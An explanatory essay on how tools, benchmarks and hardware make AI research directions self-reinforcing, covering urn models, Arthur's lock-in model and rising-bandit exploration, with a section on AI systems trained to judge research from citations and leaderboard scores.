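# How tools, benchmarks and hardware make research directions self-reinforcing, and what AI learns from the record

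## How a research direction comes to reinforce itself

A research direction is a family of methods or questions that researchers can work on. In artificial intelligence (AI), neural networks are one direction. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Another direction is symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and logical rules for a computer to apply. Directions compete for researchers, money and computing time. A direction that gets ahead also accumulates things that make later work in it easier, such as software, datasets, specialised chips, tuning tricks and people who know how to use them. Investment here means anything of this kind. It attracts more researchers, who then add to it.

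Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the options themselves. Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* opens with the example of railway track width. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with a width of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the first modern railways. New lines then matched the width of the lines they connected to. Over half of the world's routes now use this width, which dates from horse-drawn carts, although most engineers have favoured a broader one.

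Methods in science may spread in a similar way. This could affect AI systems as well as people, because developers have begun to train models on the record of past research to judge and propose research ideas.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a group trains a neural network that beats the existing methods at some task. Other groups copy it and try variations. Few of them want to write everything from scratch, so as their number grows, it becomes worthwhile for someone to build a framework such as PyTorch, which is a software library of ready-made parts for building and training models. The framework calls kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular chip. Specialists may have spent years speeding up the kernel for a common operation. An unusual operation may have no kernel at all, and the researcher has to write one or accept slow code.

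Existing users also justify the development of new chips. An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers first developed the best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), for computer graphics, while Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for neural networks. Both are very fast at matrix multiplication (multiplying grids of numbers), which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes modern chips as aimed at the commercially valuable parts of deep neural networks, meaning networks with many layers. This makes business sense because a new chip is slow and expensive to develop, and a proven use is a safer target than a speculative one. Neural networks themselves went decades without hardware that suited them.

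A benchmark is a shared test for comparing methods, usually a fixed dataset with a task and a scoring rule. It makes the next paper easier to plan, since researchers know what score they have to beat. It may also favour some methods over others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, relays Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks were partly responsible for the decline of older machine-learning methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, after deep learning took off around 2014. In their account, benchmarks reward accuracy above all, which suits deep learning because more data and computation reliably raise its scores. Where researchers need a top score to publish in a prestigious venue, improving a proven method is the safest choice. The decline alone doesn't show that benchmarks contributed to it, because the older methods would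 also have faded if deep learning was simply better.

People are the slowest part of the loop to change. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a prevalent design shapes industry standards, teaching and research priorities, and biases practitioners and policymakers in its favour. A student who has learned one framework and one style of model will start the next project with them.

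All of this makes the next result easier to produce. A newcomer to the leading direction downloads a dataset, uses an existing framework, rents accelerators and has results within weeks, while someone entering a neglected direction must first build the tools, and their early results may look poor for that reason alone. So more people join the leading direction, and the cycle repeats. It also keeps gaining new parts. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) adds AI coding agents and the tools, training data and working habits that develop around them.

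The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for one part of this loop, when an idea wins because "it is suited to the available software and hardware" rather than because it is better than other research directions. She argues that such lotteries have delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that the turn to specialised chips makes it even harder to leave "the beaten path".

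It is easy to check the first part of her definition, that a method fits the available chips. The second part, that the method did not win on quality, is harder to establish because it depends on how well rival methods would have done with tools of their own, which nobody tested.

### Three claims that people run together

People who argue about lock-in often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that history affects which direction leads, that the leading direction has less merit than some rival, and that switching to the rival now would be worth the money and effort.

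The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, drew much the same distinctions for markets, using the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats. Households swapped and rented tapes, so one format was likely to take over. If the two were equally good, VHS may have won by chance, and nobody lost anything. If Beta later proved better in ways that no early buyer could have known, the result is regrettable, but no one made a mistake. There was a correctable error only if buyers had enough information at the time to reach the better outcome and failed to coordinate, or if a switch today would repay its cost and still does not happen. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was inferior at all. They complain that writers collect evidence for the mild versions of path dependence, which are everywhere, and then draw conclusions that require the strong version,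 which the two economists think is rare.

Writing on AI is open to the same complaint. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, relates all the parts of a text to one another in parallel and so makes heavy use of matrix multiplication. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026), a position paper by an independent researcher, argues that GPUs made the transformer the easiest option, that the field "mistook convenience for a discovery about intelligence", and that developers should instead build systems from several different kinds of module. The point about GPUs is reasonable. But the support for calling the transformer a mistake comes mainly from the anatomy of the brain, along with the success of an earlier, more specialised network at recognising images from less data. Neither is evidence of how the proposed mixture would perform with as much investment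 as the transformer has had, or of whether the gain would justify the cost of new kernels, new chips and retrained staff.

A field is locked in to its leading direction when the effort and money needed to switch would outweigh the benefit to any one researcher or funder, even if a rival direction has more merit. The leading direction may still be the best option, or it may be a worse one that is not worth leaving because rebuilding would take more effort and money than the whole field would get back.

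### Merit at a level of investment

When research directions improve with use, their relative merit depends partly on how much each has been used. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) argued in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that where a technology can exist in ever more efficient versions, "superiority becomes itself a function of adoption or use". He warned historians against looking at a winner and working backwards to its innate advantages. In his account, petrol cars got ahead of steam between 1896 and 1898 because one or two models were better than the steam cars of the day. Later engineering studies suggested to him that steam might have been preferable with the same development.

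*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) illustrates the problem with a small table of invented payoffs, which Puffert borrows. Two techniques compete, and the payoff from adopting either one rises with the number of its earlier adopters.

| Earlier adopters of the technique | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
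| Payoff from B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

Suppose option A yields 10 + 0.1*n* to someone who chooses it after *n* others have, and option B yields 4 + 0.3*n*. With equal numbers of adopters, B yields more than A once *n* passes 30. The first person to choose compares 10 with 4 and takes A. That raises A's yield and leaves B's unchanged, so everyone who follows takes A too. After ninety people have adopted A, it yields 19, while B still yields 4. A newcomer who consults the record correctly sees that A is far ahead, but B would now yield 31 if those ninety people had chosen it instead.

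Observed performance is the recorded result of a method after the investment it has received, which here is 19 for A after ninety adoptions and 4 for B after none. Merit is how well a direction would do at a stated level of investment, compared with rivals given the same. Which direction has more merit depends on the number of adoptions: A leads 10 to 4 at zero, but B leads 31 to 19 at ninety.

Real measurements show a similar effect, though there it favours the leader. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one step at a time. They trained small models of both kinds, with up to a few tens of millions of parameters, and used the same method to tune the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. To reach the same error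 as the transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times.

This result suggests that suiting the chips was not the only reason the transformer won. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not hours, so the transformer gets no credit for running fast on a GPU. Later refinements don't seem to explain the widening gap either, since a transformer without several of those made after 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one. However, the LSTM was a plain single-layer version in the style of the years before transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues left out its improved descendants. They held computation and some of the tuning equal, but they could not give the older design the years of research that went to the transformer.

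### Does investment simply follow quality?

Many researchers would reply that money and effort go to neural networks because neural networks work, and that the size of the investment is itself a sign of merit. Liebowitz and Margolis make an economic argument that supports this view. An inferior outcome is an opportunity for profit. Someone who owns technique B and can foresee its later payoffs can sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the loss once B has overtaken A. A chip maker or a large laboratory could in principle do the same for a neglected research direction.

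The argument depends on foresight, however, and Puffert replies that students of path dependence are mostly interested in cases where foresight fails. A field may settle on one option before anyone knows how well the others would have worked. This is close to normal in research, since people do experiments because they cannot predict the results. The argument also depends on someone owning the option, but anyone may use a published method, so those who fund its unpromising early years may see competitors collect the returns.

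Investment probably tracks merit to some extent, and the LSTM comparison suggests that it did in one important case. But good and mediocre methods look much alike when both have received heavy investment, because both rank at the top of the results table.

### What an AI system would learn from the record

A model that learns from research outcomes learns from observed performance. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. They then used its predictions to reward a second model for the research ideas it proposed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its labels from benchmark leaderboards and suggests a similar use for its forecasters. Citations and leaderboard scores reflect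 quality, but they also reflect how much has been invested in a direction. A paper in a crowded direction has more people available to cite it than an equally good paper in a direction with few researchers, and matching by field does not remove crowding within the field.

After ninety adoptions of A in Arthur's example of two techniques, such a model would correctly predict that the next project using A will beat the next project using B. A laboratory that took this prediction as advice would then make the ninety-first adoption of A.

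The same kind of gap can appear within a single experiment. Research agents, AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments with little human direction, commonly write a program for each idea and keep the idea whose program scores best. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write fresh programs for ideas chosen this way, on tasks that involve classifying rows of data. In two set-ups, the chosen programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.48 and 0.80 accuracy points, while the fresh programs beat it by 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of the difference, which was around 0.03 points on a typical task. The cause here is luck in the coding rather than years of accumulated tools, but in both cases the idea gets credit that belongs partly to the tools or code used to test it.

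Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, is more hopeful. A model trained on existing science starts from the field's present position, but the record also contains abandoned methods and unexplained failures. Because an AI system has no career invested in the dominant technique, it might weigh these neglected options more evenly than people do. Mabrok also sees a risk that AI will mostly speed up work inside existing frameworks and so make them harder to leave. The outcome depends largely on what developers reward. An AI judge trained on citations, for example, learns from people who have careers to protect.

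## Urn models: when early luck decides and when merit wins

In Arthur's table of payoffs, the first adopter took option A because it had the higher payoff, and everyone else followed. Early choices between research directions depend more on chance. A student learns whichever method the supervisor knows, or one group publishes a good result a year before its rivals. Urn models are a way to work out how long such accidents matter. Balls of different colours stand for projects in different research directions, and drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again. Whether a better direction recovers from a bad start depends on how much each success raises the chance of the next.

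### The Pólya urn

Pólya and Eggenberger published the simplest of these urn models in 1923. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Red and black are equally likely at first. If red comes up, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of another red is 2/3. If red comes up again, the chance rises to 3/4.

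The chance of drawing ten reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, or 1/11. The chance of nine reds followed by a black is 1/110. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the chance of a sequence depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains, so it is the same whichever of the ten draws produces the black ball. A split of nine reds to one black therefore has a probability of 10 × 1/110, also 1/11. The same cancellation works for every other split, so all eleven are equally likely. With a fair coin, by contrast, five heads and five tails come up about a quarter of the time, and ten heads about once in a thousand.

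As drawing continues, red's share of the urn settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987) explain why it settles in *Non-Linear Urn Processes*. The chance of drawing red equals red's current share, so on average the share stays the same. It moves only by the luck of each draw, and each new ball moves it less as the urn fills. The third ball moves the share by about 17 percentage points, while the thousandth can move it by at most a tenth of a point.

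Someone who saw only the draws could not tell that luck had set the share. Pemantle notes that the draws have the same statistics as tosses of a biased coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand. An urn that settles at 80% red looks just like a process in which red always had an 80% chance. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for any model in which talent drives success, some model of accumulated advantage makes the same predictions over time, and vice versa. So no record of which research direction won, however long, is enough to separate merit from luck.

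### Merit under proportional growth

Now suppose red is better, so drawing red adds two new balls while drawing black still adds one. In *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn*, May and Flournoy (2009) study such urns as a way to run clinical trials. The colour of the ball determines which treatment the next patient gets, and a good response adds more balls of that colour. They show that the better treatment's share approaches 100% with certainty, whatever happens early on.

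The number of black balls also grows, but only as the square root of the number of red balls. Every ball in the urn has the same chance of being drawn next, so red grows at twice the percentage rate of black. By the time black has grown a hundredfold, red has grown roughly ten-thousandfold.

This can take a while. Starting from one ball of each colour, these are the chances that black has come up more often than red:

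| Draws so far | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worse colour leads | 32% | 15% | 5% | 1.6% |

The chance that the first ten draws are all black is still 1/11, as in the plain urn, because red's advantage has no effect until someone draws a red ball.

A merit ratio of two to one is also generous. If red added 1.1 balls on average to black's one, black's share would eventually fall in inverse proportion to the eleventh root of the number of draws, so halving it would take about 2,000 times as many draws. Merit still wins in the limit, but no research field lasts that long, so under proportional growth a lucky start for a slightly worse direction can look much like lock-in for the field's whole life.

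### When growth is stronger than proportional

Early luck can decide which colour wins if each draw still adds one ball but the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its merit times the square of its count.

Take equal merits and suppose that red comes up first. Red now has two balls to black's one, and its chance on the next draw is 4/(4 + 1). If red wins again the chance is 9/10, then 16/17. The probability that red takes every later draw is

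4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × 25/26 × … ≈ 0.54,

or exactly 2π/sinh π. In the plain Pólya urn the matching product is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × …, which shrinks to zero, so no colour ever shuts the other out. Here black may win a draw or two and still lose. Counting those runs as well, the colour that comes up first ends with a monopoly about 88% of the time.

Now give red a merit of 2 and black a merit of 1. Black's chance on the first draw is 1/(1 + 2). If it wins, its next chance is 4/(4 + 2), and the probability that it takes every draw from the start is

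1/3 × 4/6 × 9/11 × 16/18 × … ≈ 0.10.

Red wins every draw with probability 0.49. In the remaining runs, both colours win some early draws before one takes over. Counting these runs, black has about a 0.20 chance of gaining a permanent monopoly, even though it is only half as good as red.

The condition that separates the two kinds of urn is simple. Write F(*k*) for the weight of a colour that has *k* balls, so that its chance on the next draw is its own weight divided by the total. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, give the general result: one colour ends up taking every draw if, for at least one colour, the sum

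1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite, and otherwise no colour does.

The proof gives each colour its own clock, which adds a ball after a random wait that averages 1/F(*k*). Balls arrive in an order that has the same probabilities as the draws from the urn. If F(*k*) is *k* squared, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to 1.64, so the colour reaches an infinite number of balls in a finite time. Whichever colour gets there first takes all the later draws. Doubling a colour's merit halves its average time to 0.82, but because the waits are random, the slower colour still gets there first in 20% of runs. If F(*k*) is just *k*, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum has no limit. Neither colour can then reach an infinite number of balls in a finite time, so the better one always has time to catch up.

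The condition holds when the weight is the count raised to any power above 1, but it may fail when the weight grows only slightly faster than the count. With a weight of *k* log *k*, for example, the sum is still infinite and the colour with more merit still wins. The table compares three rules.

| How a colour's weight grows with its count | Equal merits | Merits of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root | Shares even out | The better colour settles at 80% |
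| In proportion | A random split, which lasts | The better colour's share approaches 100%, often slowly |
| As the square | One colour, at random, takes every later draw | From one ball each, the worse colour takes over in 20% of runs |

Luck matters most while the urn is small. Gottfried and Grosskinsky find that in a large urn under the square rule, the colour with the higher product of merit and starting share almost certainly wins. With merits of 2 and 1, the worse colour will almost certainly win once it holds more than two-thirds of the balls. Oliveira and Spencer (2005) show in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* that, for colours of equal merit, the chance of recovering from a given minority share falls exponentially with the starting number of balls.

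An early lead is a less reliable sign of the eventual winner when the strength of the feedback differs between colours. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) covers runs in which the monopoly arrives unusually late. In such runs, if the winning colour has much stronger feedback than the losing one, the losing colour is drawn most of the time early on and then never again. A research direction that gains little from its first few users but a great deal from its thousandth could trail early and win later in the same way.

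### Arthur's model of adopters with preferences

In an urn model, balls are drawn at random, whereas researchers choose methods that suit their problems. In the model Arthur published in 1989, and had worked out in a 1983 working paper, people choose deliberately, and chance enters only through the order in which they arrive.

Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters of two types. R-types naturally prefer A and S-types naturally prefer B. The types are equally common and arrive in random order, and each person takes whatever pays best at that moment. Payoffs rise with the number of earlier adopters, written n(A) and n(B). With invented numbers, they might look like this:

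| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 13.5 + n(A) | 10 + n(B) |
| S-type | 10 + n(A) | 11.5 + n(B) |

At the start, everyone follows their natural preference, so A's lead over B goes up by one when an R-type arrives and down by one when an S-type does, like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses. But if A gets two ahead, S-types do better with A than with B, and both types choose A from then on. If B gets four ahead, both types choose B. Mathematicians call these limits absorbing barriers, because the lead stops moving back and forth once it reaches one.

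For a fair coin-toss walk, the chance of hitting one barrier first is the distance to the other barrier divided by the distance between the two. A therefore wins with probability 4/6, and it takes only eight adoptions on average to reach a barrier. When B wins, as it does the other third of the time, the group ends up with the worse technology even though everyone has chosen sensibly. R-types get 3.5 less than they would have had with A at the same level of adoption and S-types get 1.5 more, an average loss of 1 per person.

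The subsidy needed to win S-types back to B grows as A gains adopters. When A first gets two ahead, S-types prefer it by only 0.5, so a subsidy of 0.6 on B would be enough. After another hundred adoptions of A, they prefer it by 100.5. Arthur concludes that small taxes and subsidies have no effect once the market has locked in, and that a government with a clear favourite should act at the outset.

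These results depend on increasing returns. If payoffs do not change with adoption, R-types always take A, S-types always take B, and the market splits evenly. If payoffs fall as a technology spreads, adopters move to whichever option is behind, and the split is again even. Arthur also allows for intermediate cases, such as gains from use that level off, where the two technologies may share the market. He offered the QWERTY keyboard as a real case of lock-in, though economists dispute it.

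### The generalised urn

Arthur's adopters and the coloured balls are both examples of a generalised urn, in which the chance of adding red can be any function of red's current share. Mathematicians call this function the urn function. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups found the model independently: Hill, Lane and Sudderth; Blum and Brennan in 1980; and Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski in 1983.

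In such an urn, red's share tends to rise when the chance of adding red is higher than that share, and to fall when the chance is lower. Suppose that each newcomer asks three researchers which method they use and follows the majority. When 60% use red, the chance that at least two of the three do is about 65%, so red tends to gain. When 40% use it, red tends to lose. An even split is therefore unstable, and the field ends up with nearly everyone on one method. Arthur and colleagues reach this result with a chemical reaction in which molecules follow the majority of three, and they list competing technologies as another application.

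Their paper also has an example in which new firms spin off from existing ones, but each has some chance of settling in any region of the country. The regional shares converge to the same pattern wherever the industry began. Pemantle describes a two-colour version whose result surprises many people. If each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other, the shares still approach fifty-fifty.

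The convergence in that theorem can be too slow to help a neglected direction. In the 1,000-to-1 urn, the total number of draws must grow by a factor of about 10 to the power 150 to halve the distance from an even split. In a ten-to-one urn, the factor is about 45. A flow of people into a minority direction therefore helps on a useful timescale only if it is a sizeable fraction of the flow into the leading one.

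### Which kind of growth does research have?

A research direction grows roughly in proportion to its size when each piece of existing work leads to new work at a steady rate. Supervisors train students who carry on with the same methods, and each paper prompts a few follow-ups. A direction with twice as many people then gains twice as many newcomers, but the number of newcomers per person stays the same.

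Shared tools can make recruitment grow faster than in proportion to a direction's size. A fast kernel or a new chip costs about the same to develop whether ten people use it or ten thousand, so a larger direction can fund better tools for everyone in it. If the number of newcomers who encounter a direction is proportional to its size, and the share who stay is too because its tools improve as it grows, then recruitment grows as the square of its size. This is the rule that can lock in an inferior option. Crowding has the opposite effect, because the next project becomes less rewarding when many groups chase the same results, and recruitment may then grow less than proportionally.

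Nobody knows which of these effects dominates in a given field. Gottfried and Grosskinsky warn that feedback functions "can barely be measured in real systems". If the number of newcomers per existing researcher rises as a direction grows, while the direction's merit and outside conditions stay the same, the feedback is stronger than proportional. A large and growing share is much weaker evidence of this, because a better method also produces one when feedback is only proportional.

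### What the models leave out

The urn model leaves out investors. A company or funder can add many balls at once, and under the square rule even one extra ball has a large effect. With equal merits and one ball of each colour, adding a second red ball before the drawing starts raises red's chance of a monopoly from 50% to 88%. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, a firm may get ahead "by chance or clever strategy", and the urn covers only chance. An investor could also back a trailing option on purpose to find out how good it becomes, but such planned exploration needs a different model.

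People in these models also don't look ahead. Arthur lists among his model's simplifications that adopters cannot wait for payoffs to improve, do not care what later adopters will do, and face no owner who could cut the price. Foresight might rescue a neglected option if its owner could subsidise early users, as Liebowitz and Margolis argue. But Arthur notes in the 1989 paper that rational expectations about other people's choices can also strengthen lock-in. For example, a student who expects most future colleagues to use one framework has a reason to learn it before it has much of a lead.

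The colours are also fixed from the start, whereas new research directions keep appearing. Suppose a newcomer with one ball and a merit of 2 enters an urn where the leader has 100 balls and a merit of 1. If chances are proportional to merit times count, the newcomer will certainly overtake the leader, typically once the leader has about 10,000 balls. If they are proportional to merit times count squared, there is a 98% chance that the newcomer never wins a draw. Real newcomers can avoid this by using the leader's tools. For example, a new type of neural network that runs on existing chips and frameworks starts with much of the leader's investment, which no urn with separate colours can represent.

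Finally, reinforcement cannot keep getting stronger. Once engineers have brought a kernel close to the limits of the chip, more users will not make it much faster. The square rule might then hold only up to 100 balls, with proportional growth afterwards. In theory, merit then wins again, because the sum of the waits becomes infinite again. But suppose the worse colour has already reached 100 balls while the better one, with twice the merit, still has one. In a typical run, the leader grows by a factor of about 10^30 before its rival reaches 100. Saturation in the leading direction therefore helps a rival only if someone has also funded the rival's development.

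## Rising bandits: choosing when payoffs grow with effort

Urn models leave out planned exploration, which is the subject of the bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In each round, a gambler chooses one of several machines, called arms, pulls it and sees what it pays. The gambler wants the largest total payout over a fixed number of rounds, but can learn about an arm only by pulling it.

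Regret is the gap between what the gambler earns and what someone who knew the arms in advance would have earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This is easy to achieve when each arm's average payoff never changes. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards* (2014) cites Lai and Robbins's classic result that regret then needs to grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. That logarithm doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

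But research directions get better as people work on them. In a rising bandit, an arm's payoff rises as the gambler pulls it or as time passes, and each gain is usually no larger than the one before. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran, 2024) mentions choosing a research area as one use of the model. Each arm is then a direction, each pull is a project, and the payoff is how well the project turns out.

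### Whose work improves the arm

An arm is rested if it improves only when the gambler pulls it, and restless if it changes with time whatever the gambler does. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) illustrates rested arms with optimisation programs that make progress only while they run. Its example of restless arms is a group of athletes who all keep training, although the trainer can enter only one of them in competitions.

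A laboratory's own tuning, in-house code and staff experience make a direction behave like a rested arm. Progress by other people makes it behave like a restless one, since a laboratory that ignores a direction for three years may come back to better software and cheaper chips. Most directions are a mix of the two, and *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) offers a framework for these mixed cases. For a whole field, most progress is rested because few outsiders will do the work. One exception is the GPU, which was developed for computer graphics and later used for neural networks.

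### A hundred rounds with two arms

Suppose arm 1 always pays 0.4, like a mature direction that has stopped improving. Arm 2 is rested and pays *n*/100 on its *n*th pull, so it starts at 0.01 and would reach 1 on the hundredth. In a second problem, arm 2 improves at the same rate but stops at 0.2. The two problems look identical for the first 20 pulls of arm 2.

| Plan for 100 rounds | Total if arm 2 keeps improving | Total if arm 2 stops at 0.2 |
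|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Always arm 2 | 50.5 | 18.1 |
| Arm 2 for 20 pulls, then arm 1 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Arm 2 until its gains stop, then the better arm | 50.5 | 33.9 |

Giving up on arm 2 after 20 pulls is worse than never trying it, because the gambler gets its poor early payoffs and leaves before the good ones. The two arms would earn the same total over 79 rounds, and arm 1 is the right choice in any shorter game.

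If arm 2 were restless and paid *t*/100 in round *t*, the gambler could take arm 1 for 40 rounds, then switch, and earn 58.3. Waiting is the best plan when others develop arm 2. But if every laboratory waits, nobody develops it and its payoff stays at 0.01.

Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016), in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, proved that when all the arms are rested and rising, the best plan is to pull a single arm throughout. If a plan splits its pulls between two arms, giving them all to the arm with the higher final payoff would yield at least as much. In this model, which leaves out ideas that one direction borrows from another, the only reason to try a second arm is to find out which is best.

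Regret can be measured in two ways. External regret compares the gambler's payoffs with those on offer in each round. A gambler who always pulls arm 1 leaves arm 2 undeveloped, so arm 2 would have yielded only 0.01 in any given round, and by this measure the gambler made no mistake. Policy regret compares the gambler's total with what a different plan would have produced, including the growth in arm 2's payoffs with investment. By that measure, the gambler lost 10.5.

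### Why large losses are unavoidable

Following arm 2 until its gains stop works fairly well in both columns of the table, but less well if the gains stop later. If arm 2 levels off at 0.4 after 40 pulls, the gambler has averaged about 0.2 per round when arm 1 would have paid 0.4, a total loss of 7.8. Skipping arm 2 avoids this loss but loses 10.5 if arm 2 would have kept improving. The gambler can't tell the two cases apart until the 7.8 is already lost. Skipping arm 2 with a probability of about 43% reduces the worst expected loss to about 4.5, and no plan can guarantee less across these two cases.

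If the example runs for 1,000 rounds and arm 2 improves at a tenth of the speed, all these losses grow about tenfold, so the average loss per round does not shrink. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, use twin problems like these to prove lower bounds, which are amounts of regret that every method must incur on at least one problem of the given kind. In the table, *T* is the number of rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

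| Conditions on the two arms | Unavoidable regret | Over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs rise by at most *g* per pull | *gT*/12 | 833 if *g* is 1 |
| Payoffs rise and gains diminish | *T*/64 | 156 |
| The same, and twins look identical for at most *T*^β pulls | *T*^β/32 | 3 if β is 1/2 |
| The same, with random noise in the payoffs | (*T*^β + *T*^(2/3))/(64√e) | 5 if β is 1/2 |

Metelli and colleagues had published the first of these bounds in 2022, answering a question Heidari and colleagues had left open. The third bound shows that a problem is manageable when the best arm must become identifiable early. If this must happen within 100 pulls out of 10,000, for example, the unavoidable loss is tiny.

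Sometimes the gambler learns which arm is better too late to benefit from switching. Blum and Ravichandran describe two arms whose payoffs rise along the same line until one levels off halfway through the game. In a game of 100 rounds, a gambler who started on that arm sees it level off at 0.5 per round, when the other arm would still start near zero. Staying earns 25 over the last 50 rounds, while switching earns 12.75. The gambler is right to stay with the worse arm, so lock-in can occur without any error of judgement.

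Heidari and colleagues nevertheless proved that the average loss per round can shrink to zero when gains diminish. This is compatible with the lower bounds because the proof fixes the payoff curves first and then lets the game get longer. Any curve with a ceiling eventually comes close to it, so a slow start matters less in a longer game. The loss of 7.8 from trying the arm that levels off at 0.4 is almost a fifth of arm 1's total payoff over 100 rounds, but only 0.2% of its total over 10,000. In the lower bounds, the slow start can get longer along with the game. Which result applies to research depends on how long a direction takes to develop compared with how long people are willing to support it.

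### How the algorithms work

When an arm's payoff rises with diminishing gains, it can never fall below its latest value or grow faster than its latest gain. The algorithm of Heidari and colleagues pulls every remaining arm once per phase and uses these limits to make two estimates of each arm's total payoff for the whole game. The pessimistic estimate is the total if the arm stops improving now, and the optimistic one is the total if it keeps improving at its latest rate until it reaches the maximum payoff. When one arm's optimistic estimate falls below another's pessimistic estimate, the algorithm permanently drops the first arm. Its regret is at most *n*τ, where *n* is the number of arms and τ is the number of pulls of each arm needed to tell the best from the rest.

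In the two-arm example, the algorithm would need 55 pulls of each arm to be sure that arm 2 is better. But the game ends after 50 pulls of each, with a total of 32.75, which is worse than any plan in the first column of the earlier table. With 1,000 rounds, and arm 2's payoff staying at 1 after its hundredth pull, the algorithm drops arm 1 after 41 pulls of each and earns about 926 out of a possible 950.5.

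Metelli and colleagues' algorithm for rested arms, R-ed-UCB, uses optimism to choose each pull. It takes an arm's latest payoff and adds the arm's latest gain once for every round in which the gambler pulled something else. This estimates what the arm's payoff would be by now if it had received every pull so far. The algorithm pulls the arm with the highest estimate. If that estimate was too high, new pulls reveal smaller gains and lower it. In the example, the algorithm first tries each arm twice. Arm 2's estimate in round *t* is *t*/100, so the algorithm stays with arm 1 until round 40 and then moves to arm 2, earning 34.7.

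Real results are noisy, so the difference between two successive results may be mostly luck. The version of the algorithm for noisy results uses a sliding window to estimate an arm's rate of improvement, comparing the average of the arm's latest results with the average of an equally long run of earlier ones. A longer window smooths out more noise but includes older results from when the arm was worse, so the algorithm makes the window a fixed fraction of the arm's pulls.

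How well this works depends on how fast the gains fade. Fiandri and colleagues bound the regret for arms whose *n*th gain in payoff is at most 1/*n*^*c*. When payoffs are noisy, and ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than *T*^(2/3) if *c* is above 3/2, and no faster than *T*^(1/*c*) if *c* is between 1 and 3/2. If *c* is 1 or less, the bound is no better than regret proportional to *T*.

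Thompson sampling dates from 1933. It keeps a probability distribution for each arm over how good that arm might be, draws one value at random from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few results has a wide distribution, so it still gets chosen now and then. The method is weaker with rising arms because poor early results drag down the average of an arm that has since improved. *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2025) adds a period of forced exploration, in which every arm gets a set number of pulls, and optionally a sliding window that discards old results.

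Their guarantees hold even without diminishing gains. They depend on σ, the number of pulls the best arm needs before its running average exceeds what any other arm would average over the whole game. In the two-arm example, σ is 80. With *K* arms, every method has regret of at least *K*(σ − 2)/64 on some problem, if σ is less than half the number of rounds.

Tests of these methods give conflicting results, and σ helps explain why. When the task was to choose among classifiers learning from film reviews, plain Thompson sampling beat R-ed-UCB, which the 2025 paper attributes to a low σ. But in the 2024 paper, Fiandri and colleagues built a two-arm problem in which the better arm shows its quality only after many pulls. R-ed-UCB did best in the long run, while a sliding-window version of Thompson sampling began to react only after about 100,000 rounds.

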